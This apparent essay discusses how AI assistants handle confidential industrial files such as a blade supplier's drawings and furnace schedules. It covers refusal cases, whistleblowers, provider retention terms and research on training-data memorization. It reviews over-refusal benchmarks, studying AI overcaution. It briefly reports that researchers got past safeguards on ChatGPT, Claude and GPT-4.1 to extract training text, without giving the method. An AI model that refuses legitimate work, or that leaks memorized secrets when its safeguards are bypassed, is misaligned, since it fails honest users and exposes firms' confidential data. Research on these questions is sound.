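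The value called "care" may matter most for the presumption of rights. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms. Engineers and lawyers are expected to keep a client's confidence, so the model has reason to ask about the client's consent when a drawing plainly belongs to a client. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes in detail a new section on context, which covers when a model should use information from earlier conversations, memory, files and tools. Where that information may go next is only one of the section's topics.

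Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness here, because an honest engineer using a client's drawing presents a difficult case. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI acknowledges the models in its products do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a rule in the document is weak evidence of what ChatGPT will do with a particular file.

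### Why presume a right to use the file

Most people who show an assistant a confidential document are doing their jobs. Nobody knows what share of these documents are stolen, but refusing every suspicious upload could turn away far more honest users than thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 10,000 confidential uploads are stolen, and that an assistant flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If it refused every upload it flagged, it would turn away 18 thieves and 499 honest users, or about 28 honest users for each thief. If ten times as many uploads were stolen, it would still turn away nearly three honest users for each thief.

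The 5% is probably optimistic, because the assistant cannot see the contracts that permit people to use another company's drawings. Suppliers, repair shops, patent lawyers and insurance investigators would normally have such drawings. Asking every user for proof of permission would not help much, since the assistant could not tell a genuine agreement from a fake.

Refusing to summarize a drawing's dimensions doesn't keep them secret from an engineer who already has the file and can read them.

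It's plausible that refusals drive staff to unapproved tools, as people often claim, but there is little evidence for it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found more risky uploads where employers had banned generative AI, but an employer's ban is not a refusal by an assistant. In the lawsuit covered by Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes*, an advisory firm accuses a former employee of recording confidential client meetings with an unapproved note-taking app before leaving for a competitor. If true, this shows how easily staff can find another tool, but not that refusals push them to look for one.

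When an approved assistant refuses to work on a client's confidential drawing, some employees may paste it into a personal chatbot account, which isn't covered by the company's contract and access limits. If even a modest share of them do this, the refusal seems to leave the client worse off.

### Why the presumption needs limits

The people the presumption puts at risk aren't part of the conversation. The engine manufacturer never agreed to OpenAI's terms and doesn't know that the supplier's engineer has uploaded its drawing, so it can't object. A usage policy that makes users promise to respect other people's rights lets the provider blame the user for a breach, but it does little to protect the manufacturer.

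An assistant can also give a user who already has a confidential file something new, because the user may not be able to use the file without help. For example, someone at a rival shop might obtain the supplier's furnace schedule. The rival has a different furnace and a slightly different alloy, so copying the numbers would probably ruin a batch of blades. An assistant could explain what each stage does, adapt the temperatures, write the furnace control program and plan the trials, which would give the rival a working process that the stolen page alone did not provide.

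Before AI, the rival would have needed a metallurgist for this, and the metallurgist might have asked where the schedule came from. People who steal industrial secrets have usually had to involve colleagues, any of whom could object or report them. An assistant removes that check if it never asks where the information came from.

This is a particular problem for the transformation rule. Translating or summarizing most documents is clerical work. But if a stolen schedule is in Japanese and nobody at the rival company reads Japanese, the translation is what makes it useful to them. How much the assistant adds for this user matters more than what the task is called.

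A rule that reacts to stated intent will mostly catch careless people, because a thief can keep quiet about their plans, and others will learn to say less. This is a reason not to rely on the assistant as the main defense, and limiting access to the original files protects them far more. It is a weaker reason to drop the rule altogether, since people tell chatbots a surprising amount.

On balance, an assistant should presume good faith unless evidence overturns that presumption. Starting from suspicion would inconvenience many honest users to stop a few thieves, most of whom could go elsewhere. But an assistant should need much less evidence to refuse to turn a file into a product than to refuse to explain an abbreviation on the title block.

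### Six cases

Besides helping or refusing, an assistant can help and mention a concern, ask one question first, or do the harmless part of a task and leave the rest. Asking a question is only a small inconvenience to users. In the made-up example, 499 honest users would each have to answer one, but they could then carry on working.

The table applies this to people at or around the blade supplier. It assumes an ordinary outside AI service unless it states otherwise.

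| Case | Recommended response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One's own secret: the supplier's owner uploads the furnace schedule | Help. If the account's terms allow training, mention that once. | The owner may share the schedule with anyone, but may not realize that the terms could weaken its legal protection. |
| An employer's secret on a personal account: an engineer pastes in the schedule at home | Warn, suggest the company's approved tool, and answer in general terms without asking for more of the schedule. | The purpose is probably honest, but the engineer can't accept the provider's terms on the employer's behalf. |
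| A client's drawing under a nondisclosure agreement | Ask whether the client allows outside AI services. Help if the user confirms it. Otherwise, work from a description that leaves out the client's details. | Making the part is a proper purpose, but only the client can approve a new recipient. |
| A former employer's files: a new hire wants to adapt furnace settings from the last job | Decline to use the files. Help develop a process from public sources and the supplier's own trials, and suggest telling a lawyer about the files. | Permission to use the settings normally ends with the job, and adapting them would give the new employer the benefit. |
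| A rival's leaked document: a manager asks for its best ideas | Refuse to extract or adapt the contents. Help the manager stop circulating it and write to the company's lawyer. | The manager knows that the rival did not consent, and the assistant's work would turn the leak into an advantage. |
| A document marked as export-controlled | Don't repeat the contents or send them to any tool. Refer the user to the company's export compliance staff. On a system that the company has cleared for such data and such users, help normally. | Neither the user nor the client can waive the controls, and an honest mistake can still be a violation. |

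The client's drawing is the most debatable row. I think the assistant should ask whether the client has agreed to the upload, rather than stop. The upload has probably broken the agreement already, but stopping protects the client very little once the provider has the file, and a question may prevent many more uploads. An engineer could lie in reply, but most engineers in this position just haven't thought about it, and a specific question is often enough to make them check. If the engineer says that the client has agreed, the assistant should generally accept that. For export-controlled data, it should rely on what the deployer has checked instead.

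The rows for former employers and rivals depend on facts that a short description can leave out. A consultant may have kept the right to reuse her own calculations. A lawyer defending the rival in court has to read the disputed document, and an assistant that refused to summarize it would be useless for that work. A leaked file may be so widely known that it is no longer secret, and a journalist may have good reason to explain it to the public. Buying a competitor's blade and cutting it open is lawful reverse engineering, even if the request sounds like theft. The assistant should therefore base a refusal on what the user has told it about the purpose and the source, not on the words "competitor" and "confidential" appearing together.

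If an assistant ended every answer about an industrial document with a paragraph on confidentiality, engineers would soon skip it, even when it mattered. The assistant should warn the user once, before asking for another file. It should say what it has noticed, such as a customer's confidentiality notice on a drawing, and what the user can do about it.

### The Dorsia lawsuit

In November 2026, Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in New York state court. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that he used a Claude account the company paid for to plan a move to a rival startup, Rumor. It also alleges that he ignored Claude's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took Dorsia's confidential information with him. No court has found these allegations to be true.

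If Dorsia is right, the warning failed to stop the engineer. This doesn't show that warnings are ineffective, because almost all the cases that lead to lawsuits will be ones where the warning failed. Someone who asks Claude the same question, takes the warning seriously and leaves the files behind doesn't get sued, so nobody hears about it.

The warning may matter more in court. People accused of taking secrets often say they didn't realize the material was confidential or thought they were allowed to keep it. That is harder to argue if an assistant told them otherwise in writing, though this helps the company only after the harm has been done.

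Whether a refusal would have done more depends on what Claude was doing. Planning to leave a job is lawful, even if the next job is with a competitor. Someone planning to leave might reasonably ask about notice periods, a noncompete clause or how to tell the boss. Refusing to answer would protect employers from ordinary competition, and the assistant would miss the chance to explain which files the person has to leave behind. A senior engineer presumably already had access to much of the company's information, and refusing career advice would not have removed that access.

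Refusal would have mattered if the engineer had asked Claude to do something with the confidential information, such as choosing which files would be most useful to Rumor or rewriting Dorsia's code to hide its origin, because Claude's work would then have contributed to the taking. So the sensible response to a departing employee is to answer questions about leaving, warn plainly about the files, and refuse any task that uses them for the new employer. Claude follows Anthropic's constitution, not OpenAI's Spec. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as more concerned with character than with rules of action, but it's hard to see why the right response in this case should differ between the two documents.

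A new employer also has reason to want its own assistant to refuse, because a refusal leaves a much better record than helping would. Law360 reported that xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. If a new hire at the blade supplier tells the company's assistant that some furnace settings came from their last job, and the assistant adapts them anyway, the supplier's logs would contain the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

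### Whistleblowers

Suppose an inspector at the blade supplier discovers from the furnace log that several batches spent half the required time at temperature, although their certificates say they had the full treatment. The log is the best evidence, but it also reveals the supplier's secret schedule. The inspector asks an assistant for help with a report to the aviation regulator.

This looks like theft on the surface, because an employee is taking a document marked confidential out of the company against the employer's wishes, and may even say so. An assistant that refused every request to disclose a trade secret without permission would refuse this one.

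American law protects such reports. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation need not be a crime. The Act also protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot see. An employee who sues over retaliation for such a report may give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it is filed under seal.

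Employers are supposed to tell employees about the immunity in agreements that cover confidential information. An employer that leaves out this notice can't collect extra damages or attorney fees under the Act from an employee who never received it. The European directive on trade secrets has a related exception for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

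The immunity is narrow. It doesn't cover posting the furnace log online or sending it to a competitor, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a colleague's account to get it. It applies only to trade secret law, so it doesn't lift export controls on the military variant. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had given company documents to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the company's suit at the outset because it did not yet have the facts to judge the defense.

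The Act may not protect what the inspector tells an assistant, because an AI company is neither a government official nor a lawyer. The Act covers disclosures to officials made "directly or indirectly", and the inspector could argue that using software to prepare the report is part of an indirect disclosure, but relying on that argument would be unwise. The inspector also shouldn't assume that the chat is privileged, given Judge Rakoff's ruling on the reports that Bradley Heppner wrote with Claude.

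The assistant can still do most of what the inspector needs without the secret itself. It can explain the immunity, help set out the dates and batch numbers, and suggest describing the false certificates without the furnace temperatures. It should recommend that the inspector consult a lawyer before sending anything. If the inspector is using the company's own assistant, the assistant should say right away that the employer may be able to read the conversation.

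A thief could pretend to be a whistleblower but would gain little, because a letter to a regulator about false certificates does not help anyone make turbine blades. If the supposed whistleblower then asks to adapt the schedule to another furnace, the purpose has changed and the assistant should stop. The assistant can also notice if someone wants to collect the company's entire process library to prove one false certificate.

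Refusing every request that involves confidential information would do the most harm to people who have little other help. A large company accused of falsifying records has lawyers and probably several AI tools, while an inspector who is afraid of being fired may have only a chatbot. If the assistant refuses to help the inspector just because the information is labelled confidential, it gives the inspector wrong legal advice and leaves defective blades in service.

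### Over-refusal

Such a refusal is an example of over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers have measured over-refusal mostly with short, harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built a test called *XSTest* from 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. The researchers suggested that models reacted to individual words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

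*OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts that look risky but are acceptable to answer and 600 truly harmful ones. Language models produced the acceptable prompts by rewriting harmful requests. The tested models that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally rejected more of the acceptable ones too, which suggests that many models had become safer partly by refusing more of everything. One weakness is that other models classified which rewritten prompts were acceptable, and their classifications of borderline prompts are open to dispute.

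These tests are a poor guide to how often today's assistants refuse, because the models have changed so much. They also contain little that resembles industrial work. An engineer's request seldom sounds violent. It resembles a harmful request because it contains a confidentiality notice, a competitor's name or a phrase such as "reverse engineer". A model could score very well on both tests and still refuse to help a patent lawyer compare two confidential designs.

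Researchers could test an assistant's judgment with pairs of requests about the same engineering drawing. In one, the user says the drawing came from a customer and asks for a tolerance check under an agreement that permits it. In the other, the user says it came from a competitor's stolen laptop. An assistant that refuses both requests is reacting to the drawing, and one that helps with both is ignoring what the user said. Researchers should report the share of legitimate requests the assistant refuses separately from the share of illegitimate ones it carries out, because a single average would hide the fact that a model refuses everything. They should also count warnings and questions separately from refusals, since one sensible question barely delays an engineer who then gets an answer.

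## What providers keep, and how training can leak it

The kind of account the engineer used mostly determines how long the provider keeps the uploaded blade drawing, who may read it, and whether it can end up in a training set.

### Consumer and business accounts

OpenAI may train on prompts, answers and uploaded files from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. It trains on data from its business plans and its API (the interface companies use to connect their own software to a model) only if the organization has agreed to share that data. Since October 2025, Anthropic has required users of personal Claude accounts to choose whether it may train on their chats. Google trains on chats in the personal Gemini app while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

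The table shows how long each provider keeps content. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers individuals, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which covers companies.

| Account | Training | Standard retention | What stays longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | De-identified copies, and anything OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
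| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Stored files and fine-tuning data, until the customer deletes them |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for chats Anthropic may train on, up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Claude API | Depends on the commercial contract | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content |
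| Gemini app, personal | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Up to 3 years for chats that a person has reviewed |

Deleting a chat doesn't always remove the secret. If a Google reviewer has already seen the chat with the blade drawing, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the engineer deletes it. Turning Keep Activity off shortens retention to 72 hours and stops Google from training on new chats, unless the user sends feedback. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, even on business accounts, so an engineer who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about the furnace may greatly extend how long Anthropic keeps the schedule. A Claude user who withdraws permission to train can't remove a chat from a model that Anthropic has already trained on it.

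De-identification protects industrial secrets less than personal ones. Removing an engineer's name from a chat protects the engineer, but a furnace schedule in the same chat is still just as useful to a rival.

OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors read content from its consumer services to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats, and may do so for safety reasons even when Keep Activity is off. Both tell consumers not to enter sensitive material they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. On work or school Google accounts, an administrator controls the activity settings, and different data terms may apply.

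### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, but some of the features an engineering firm would most want are ineligible. These include stored files, searchable document collections and fine-tuning, and OpenAI may keep data from them even when zero retention is on. If the assistant calls an outside tool, that tool's operator follows its own retention policy. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read content that its classifiers flag.

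Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from a group of its most capable models, which now includes Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

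After business customers objected, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days as the default, but eligible customers can get zero retention for their own internal applications for a limited time, while Anthropic phases in a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. The trade press reported a reversal, and CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

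A supplier that has promised its customer that no outside company will store the drawing therefore has to check the terms for each model and feature. A general statement that the company "has zero data retention" isn't enough, and upgrading to a newer model could break the promise even if the contract doesn't change.

### When a court wants the logs

A court can override the standard retention periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and in 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. For several months, OpenAI therefore had to keep a chat containing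 the blade drawing even if an engineer on a covered plan deleted it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with websites the publishers had named. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

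The publishers also obtained court orders requiring OpenAI to hand over chats. One order covers a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, none of them from business or API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Anonymizing the 20 million chats removes names but leaves technical details such as furnace temperatures. If an engineer pasted the schedule into a personal account in 2023, there is some chance it is now among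 the evidence in a newspaper's lawsuit.

As of November 2, the judge had not yet ruled on the main question in the case, whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers have also asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

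### How a model memorizes

If a provider trains on the furnace schedule, the model may reveal it even to people who have no access to the stored logs.

Developers train a language model by having it predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns this way. For example, a model trained on a lot of metallurgy can predict that a temperature will follow the words "hold at". But it can't infer from general patterns that a particular supplier holds its blades for 47 minutes, so it can predict that number reliably only by storing it. Each extra copy of the supplier's schedule in the training data makes "47" more probable. If somebody later writes a prompt that resembles the text leading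 up to the number, the model may produce it.

The chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token₁ | prompt) × P(token₂ | prompt, token₁) × …

Small differences in the probability of each token therefore greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage. A model that gives each correct token a 99% chance will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time, while one that gives each a 50% chance will do so about once in a quadrillion attempts.

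*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to distinguish memorization from extractability, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a passage if it gives the passage a higher probability than general predictability can explain. The passage is extractable if the model is also nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to show that it had memorized certain book passages, even though no one could ever extract them by asking. A model could likewise memorize the supplier's schedule without any user ever seeing it.

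Researchers compare training passages with similar passages the model never saw to find out how much apparent memorization general predictability can explain. The comparison makes a large difference for short texts. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed about 7.5% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia passages in its training data, and did so about a quarter as often for comparable unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was good guessing.

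### The exposure score

Many industrial secrets are short, so researchers need a way to detect partial memorization of a few numbers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed one in 2019. They planted a random secret in the training data, then had the trained model rank all the values the secret could have had, from most to least probable. The exposure score is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

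Suppose a researcher makes up a furnace schedule by choosing at random from 64 temperatures, 32 holding times and 32 cooling rates, then plants it in a model's training data. There are 65,536 possible schedules, and log₂ of 65,536 is 16. If the trained model ranks the planted schedule first, the exposure is 16 bits, the maximum. If it ranks the schedule 16th, the exposure is 16 − log₂ 16 = 12 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the schedule would on average rank it near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

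An exposure of 12 would be serious for a real schedule. A rival who tried the settings in the order the model ranked them would find the right ones on the 16th furnace trial instead of searching tens of thousands of possibilities, even if the model never printed the schedule when asked. But real schedules aren't random, and a model might rank one highly because it makes good metallurgical sense. The test therefore needs a made-up secret or a comparison with a model that never saw the real schedule.

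### What makes memorization more likely

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce training text word for word, including people's contact details. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues used a simple attack to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and extract training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts later findings that memorization generally increases with the size of the model and the number of times a text appears in the training data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) adds that rare or unique sequences and longer prompts also increase the risk. The blade schedule is distinctive, which makes it more likely to be memorized, but a large training set would probably contain very few copies of it, which makes memorization less likely.

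To estimate how much a model can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained some on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement must come from storage. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts.

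At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of that text word for word. On ordinary text, their models memorized until they were full and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

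This is reassuring about the average document, but it offers little reassurance about any particular one. A schedule of twelve temperatures and twelve times, at 10 bits per number, comes to 240 bits, which would fit in fewer than 70 parameters. The model has plenty of room for the schedule, so whether it stores it depends on how strongly training favors doing so.

### Recent extraction of books

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only long stretches of nearly identical text, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok.

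Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. All four models are now old. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows similar variation among models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized all or most of several books, but most models had memorized little of other books.

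Ordinary use produces far fewer copies. OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one party in a lawsuit, but it isn't surprising, since few people ask ChatGPT to reproduce news articles. It is consistent with the book results, because those researchers were trying to extract text.

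### A drawing seen once

*Harry Potter* is very different from a confidential blade drawing. People have copied and quoted it all over the internet, so a model may be trained on the same sentences many times. Anyone can also look up the opening lines and prompt the model with them, but an outsider who wants the drawing doesn't know how it begins.

The evidence closest to the supplier's situation comes from *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorization. Researchers inserted sensitive text into the training data a controlled number of times. Memorization depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so if a password appeared once, a model memorized it better when the training set was small. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared only early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language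 Models* (2026) found that a lot of memorization happens early in training. The two findings are consistent if later copies of the text keep the memorization from fading.

So a single upload that ends up in a very large model's training data probably won't come out again as text, but this isn't guaranteed. Hubble's largest models have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has, and larger models memorize more. The consumer terms also don't specify when in training a provider uses chats. If it uses them late, in a smaller set of examples, both of Hubble's findings suggest a higher risk.

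The same information may also appear in the stored data more than once. Five engineers on the blade team might each upload the process sheet, and the customer's staff might upload the drawing it came from. Because chat products resend earlier messages, a provider that stored every prompt separately could have a dozen copies from one afternoon's work.

### Models fine-tuned on a firm's own designs

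The risk is much greater when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Memorization is more likely then because the company's designs make up a large share of the new data, the training often goes over them several times, and they come last in training.

Chip designers have studied this more than metallurgists have. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of circuit designs plus 703 modules of their own, all written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They varied the settings to produce 27 versions, then prompted each with the instructions used in fine-tuning. They measured leakage by how much of each generated circuit behaved like the original, and the average match ranged from 18% to 47% across the versions. In a separate test of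 code structure, up to 38% of the outputs were similar enough to count as leaks.

The 47% figure is the average share of checked points at which the circuits matched, not the share of designs the model gave away. Some of those matches would have occurred anyway, because much circuit design follows common practice. In a related test with different prompts, a circuit counted as a success if it matched the original at 80% of the points. Models trained on the private modules did only 1.4 percentage points better than models that weren't on a single attempt, and 5.4 points better with ten attempts. The leakage test also gave the user the exact wording of the instructions, which an outsider wouldn't have, though a colleague on another project might come close just by describing the part they need.

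The version that wrote the best code also had the most structural leakage, which is more worrying for companies. A firm fine-tunes a model to teach it the firm's designs, so some of what the security department sees as a leak is what the engineers wanted the model to learn.

Searching the output for copied text won't catch every leak. Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) point out in *CircuitGuard* that two pieces of circuit code can describe the same hardware even if they look quite different. Similarly, a furnace schedule converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit shares almost no numbers with the original but hardens blades equally well.

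Companies often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the main model unchanged. Even a small adapter can hold enough confidential data to be a risk. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter stored at least 2 bits per parameter in one test. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store 2.5 megabytes, or more than 80,000 schedules of 240 bits each.

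The supplier should also consider who will use the model. It can restrict the drawing on the shared drive to the blade team, but once it has trained a model on the drawing, anyone who can use the model might get its contents. If the supplier works for two competing engine manufacturers, it should fine-tune a separate adapter for each, with both customers' consent, or keep their drawings out of training and let the assistant look them up under the existing file permissions. Looking files up also has risks, but the supplier can at least revoke access to a file.

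### Defenses and their limits

Filtering removes sensitive documents before training. It works well for files with a confidentiality notice or a recognizable format, but badly for a column of dimensions copied into a spreadsheet. Providers can also filter outputs, as OpenAI does for books and articles, but the filter needs something to compare the output with, so a firm would have to give the provider its secrets to have them blocked.

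Deduplication removes repeated copies, which are one of the main causes of memorization. Exact copies are easy to find, but revised drawings, retyped tables and converted units are much harder, and even perfect deduplication leaves one copy. Hubble also suggests using a larger training set, so that sensitive text is a smaller share of it, and putting that text early in training. Neither measure is much use to a small supplier with a few hundred process sheets.

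Before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues tried disguising their designs with logic locking, which changes a circuit so that it works properly only with a secret key. Leakage fell by nearly 10 percentage points on average, but the quality of the generated code fell by almost 11 points for the best model. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a furnace schedule, since wrong temperatures would teach the model wrong metallurgy.

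Unlearning tries to remove particular material from a finished model, which would be the natural remedy after an accidental upload. CircuitGuard takes a milder approach, weakening 275 internal features associated with the protected designs whenever the model runs. This reduced similarity to those designs by up to 80%. The "proprietary" designs in the experiment were public ones that the researchers had labelled as secret, so the base model may already have been trained on some of them. Because the method acts only while the model is running, anyone who has the underlying model can presumably switch it off. Mashnoor and colleagues note that an alternative method, which retrains the model, can remove too much and damage its other work. A provider that promises to "unlearn" a drawing should therefore have to show how it tested the result.

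Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer limits how much each record can influence training and adds random noise, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without that record. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

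Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Smaller values give stronger protection but require more noise, which usually makes the model worse.

The guarantee covers one record, so it weakens when many employees paste the same secret. Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0, and a model trained without the furnace schedule has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. If one employee's chat contains the schedule, the chance can rise by a factor of at most e^0.5, to about 1.65 in a million. If 20 employees paste it into 20 chats, the factor becomes e^(20 × 0.5), or about 22,000, and the maximum chance rises to 2.2%. With 28 employees, the maximum exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance.

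These are upper limits, and the actual chance might still be tiny, but a firm that was relying on the guarantee has lost it. Restoring the original protection for 20 copies would require an ε of 0.025 per record, which means adding far more noise. A provider could instead treat everything from one company as a single record, but not if employees use personal accounts and the provider doesn't know where they work.

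### Why a leak is hard to prove

Suppose a rival starts selling blades with suspiciously similar properties, and the supplier learns that one of its engineers once pasted the schedule into a chatbot. Even if the chatbot now gives the right temperatures, it may have worked them out from public metallurgy or found them through a web search, without memorizing them. The rival may also have cut open a blade or hired a former employee.

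Statistical tests can help with the question of whether a model trained on a document, but less than one might hope. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included. Unusual texts may be easier. Cooper and colleagues score the suspect text and N comparable texts that the model definitely never saw, then calculate:

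p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 comparison schedules scores as high, p is 1 in 100, so an unseen schedule would do this well only 1% of the time. It is hard to find 99 comparable schedules that were certainly not in the training data, because other firms keep theirs secret too. A low score also doesn't show that the provider left the schedule out of training, because a model can train on a document without memorizing it.

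A firm can prepare better evidence in advance by planting a random detail in its documents, such as a meaningless reference number. All the numbers it could have chosen then serve as the comparison group. The firm can judge the strength of the evidence directly from the exposure score, because a randomly chosen number that the model never saw has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching an exposure of 12. But the firm needs the model's probabilities to calculate the score, and commercial services don't always provide them. Ahmed and colleagues had to work from the text of the answers alone. The test also can't identify who supplied the document or show that the rival ever used it.

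The provider's records would usually be better evidence. They could show which account uploaded the schedule, whether the account's settings allowed training, and which model's training data included it. But the provider may have deleted its logs after 30 days. Zero data retention helps protect the secret, but it may also mean the provider never kept logs that could show what happened to it. A firm that wants to be able to prove a leak should keep its own dated record of what staff upload and to which service.

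A dispute in mathematics shows how little outsiders can establish without such records. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported both positions in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

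The two sides are partly talking about different routes by which the method could have reached the agents. If somebody at OpenAI had heard about the method and suggested it to them, the model wouldn't have needed to train on anything. So even if OpenAI is right that the prompts had no influence, that alone doesn't answer Buckmaster's main complaint. Its separate denial of having seen the work therefore matters too. Similarity between the methods doesn't prove that either route was involved, because a capable system working on a famous problem could find the same approach independently.

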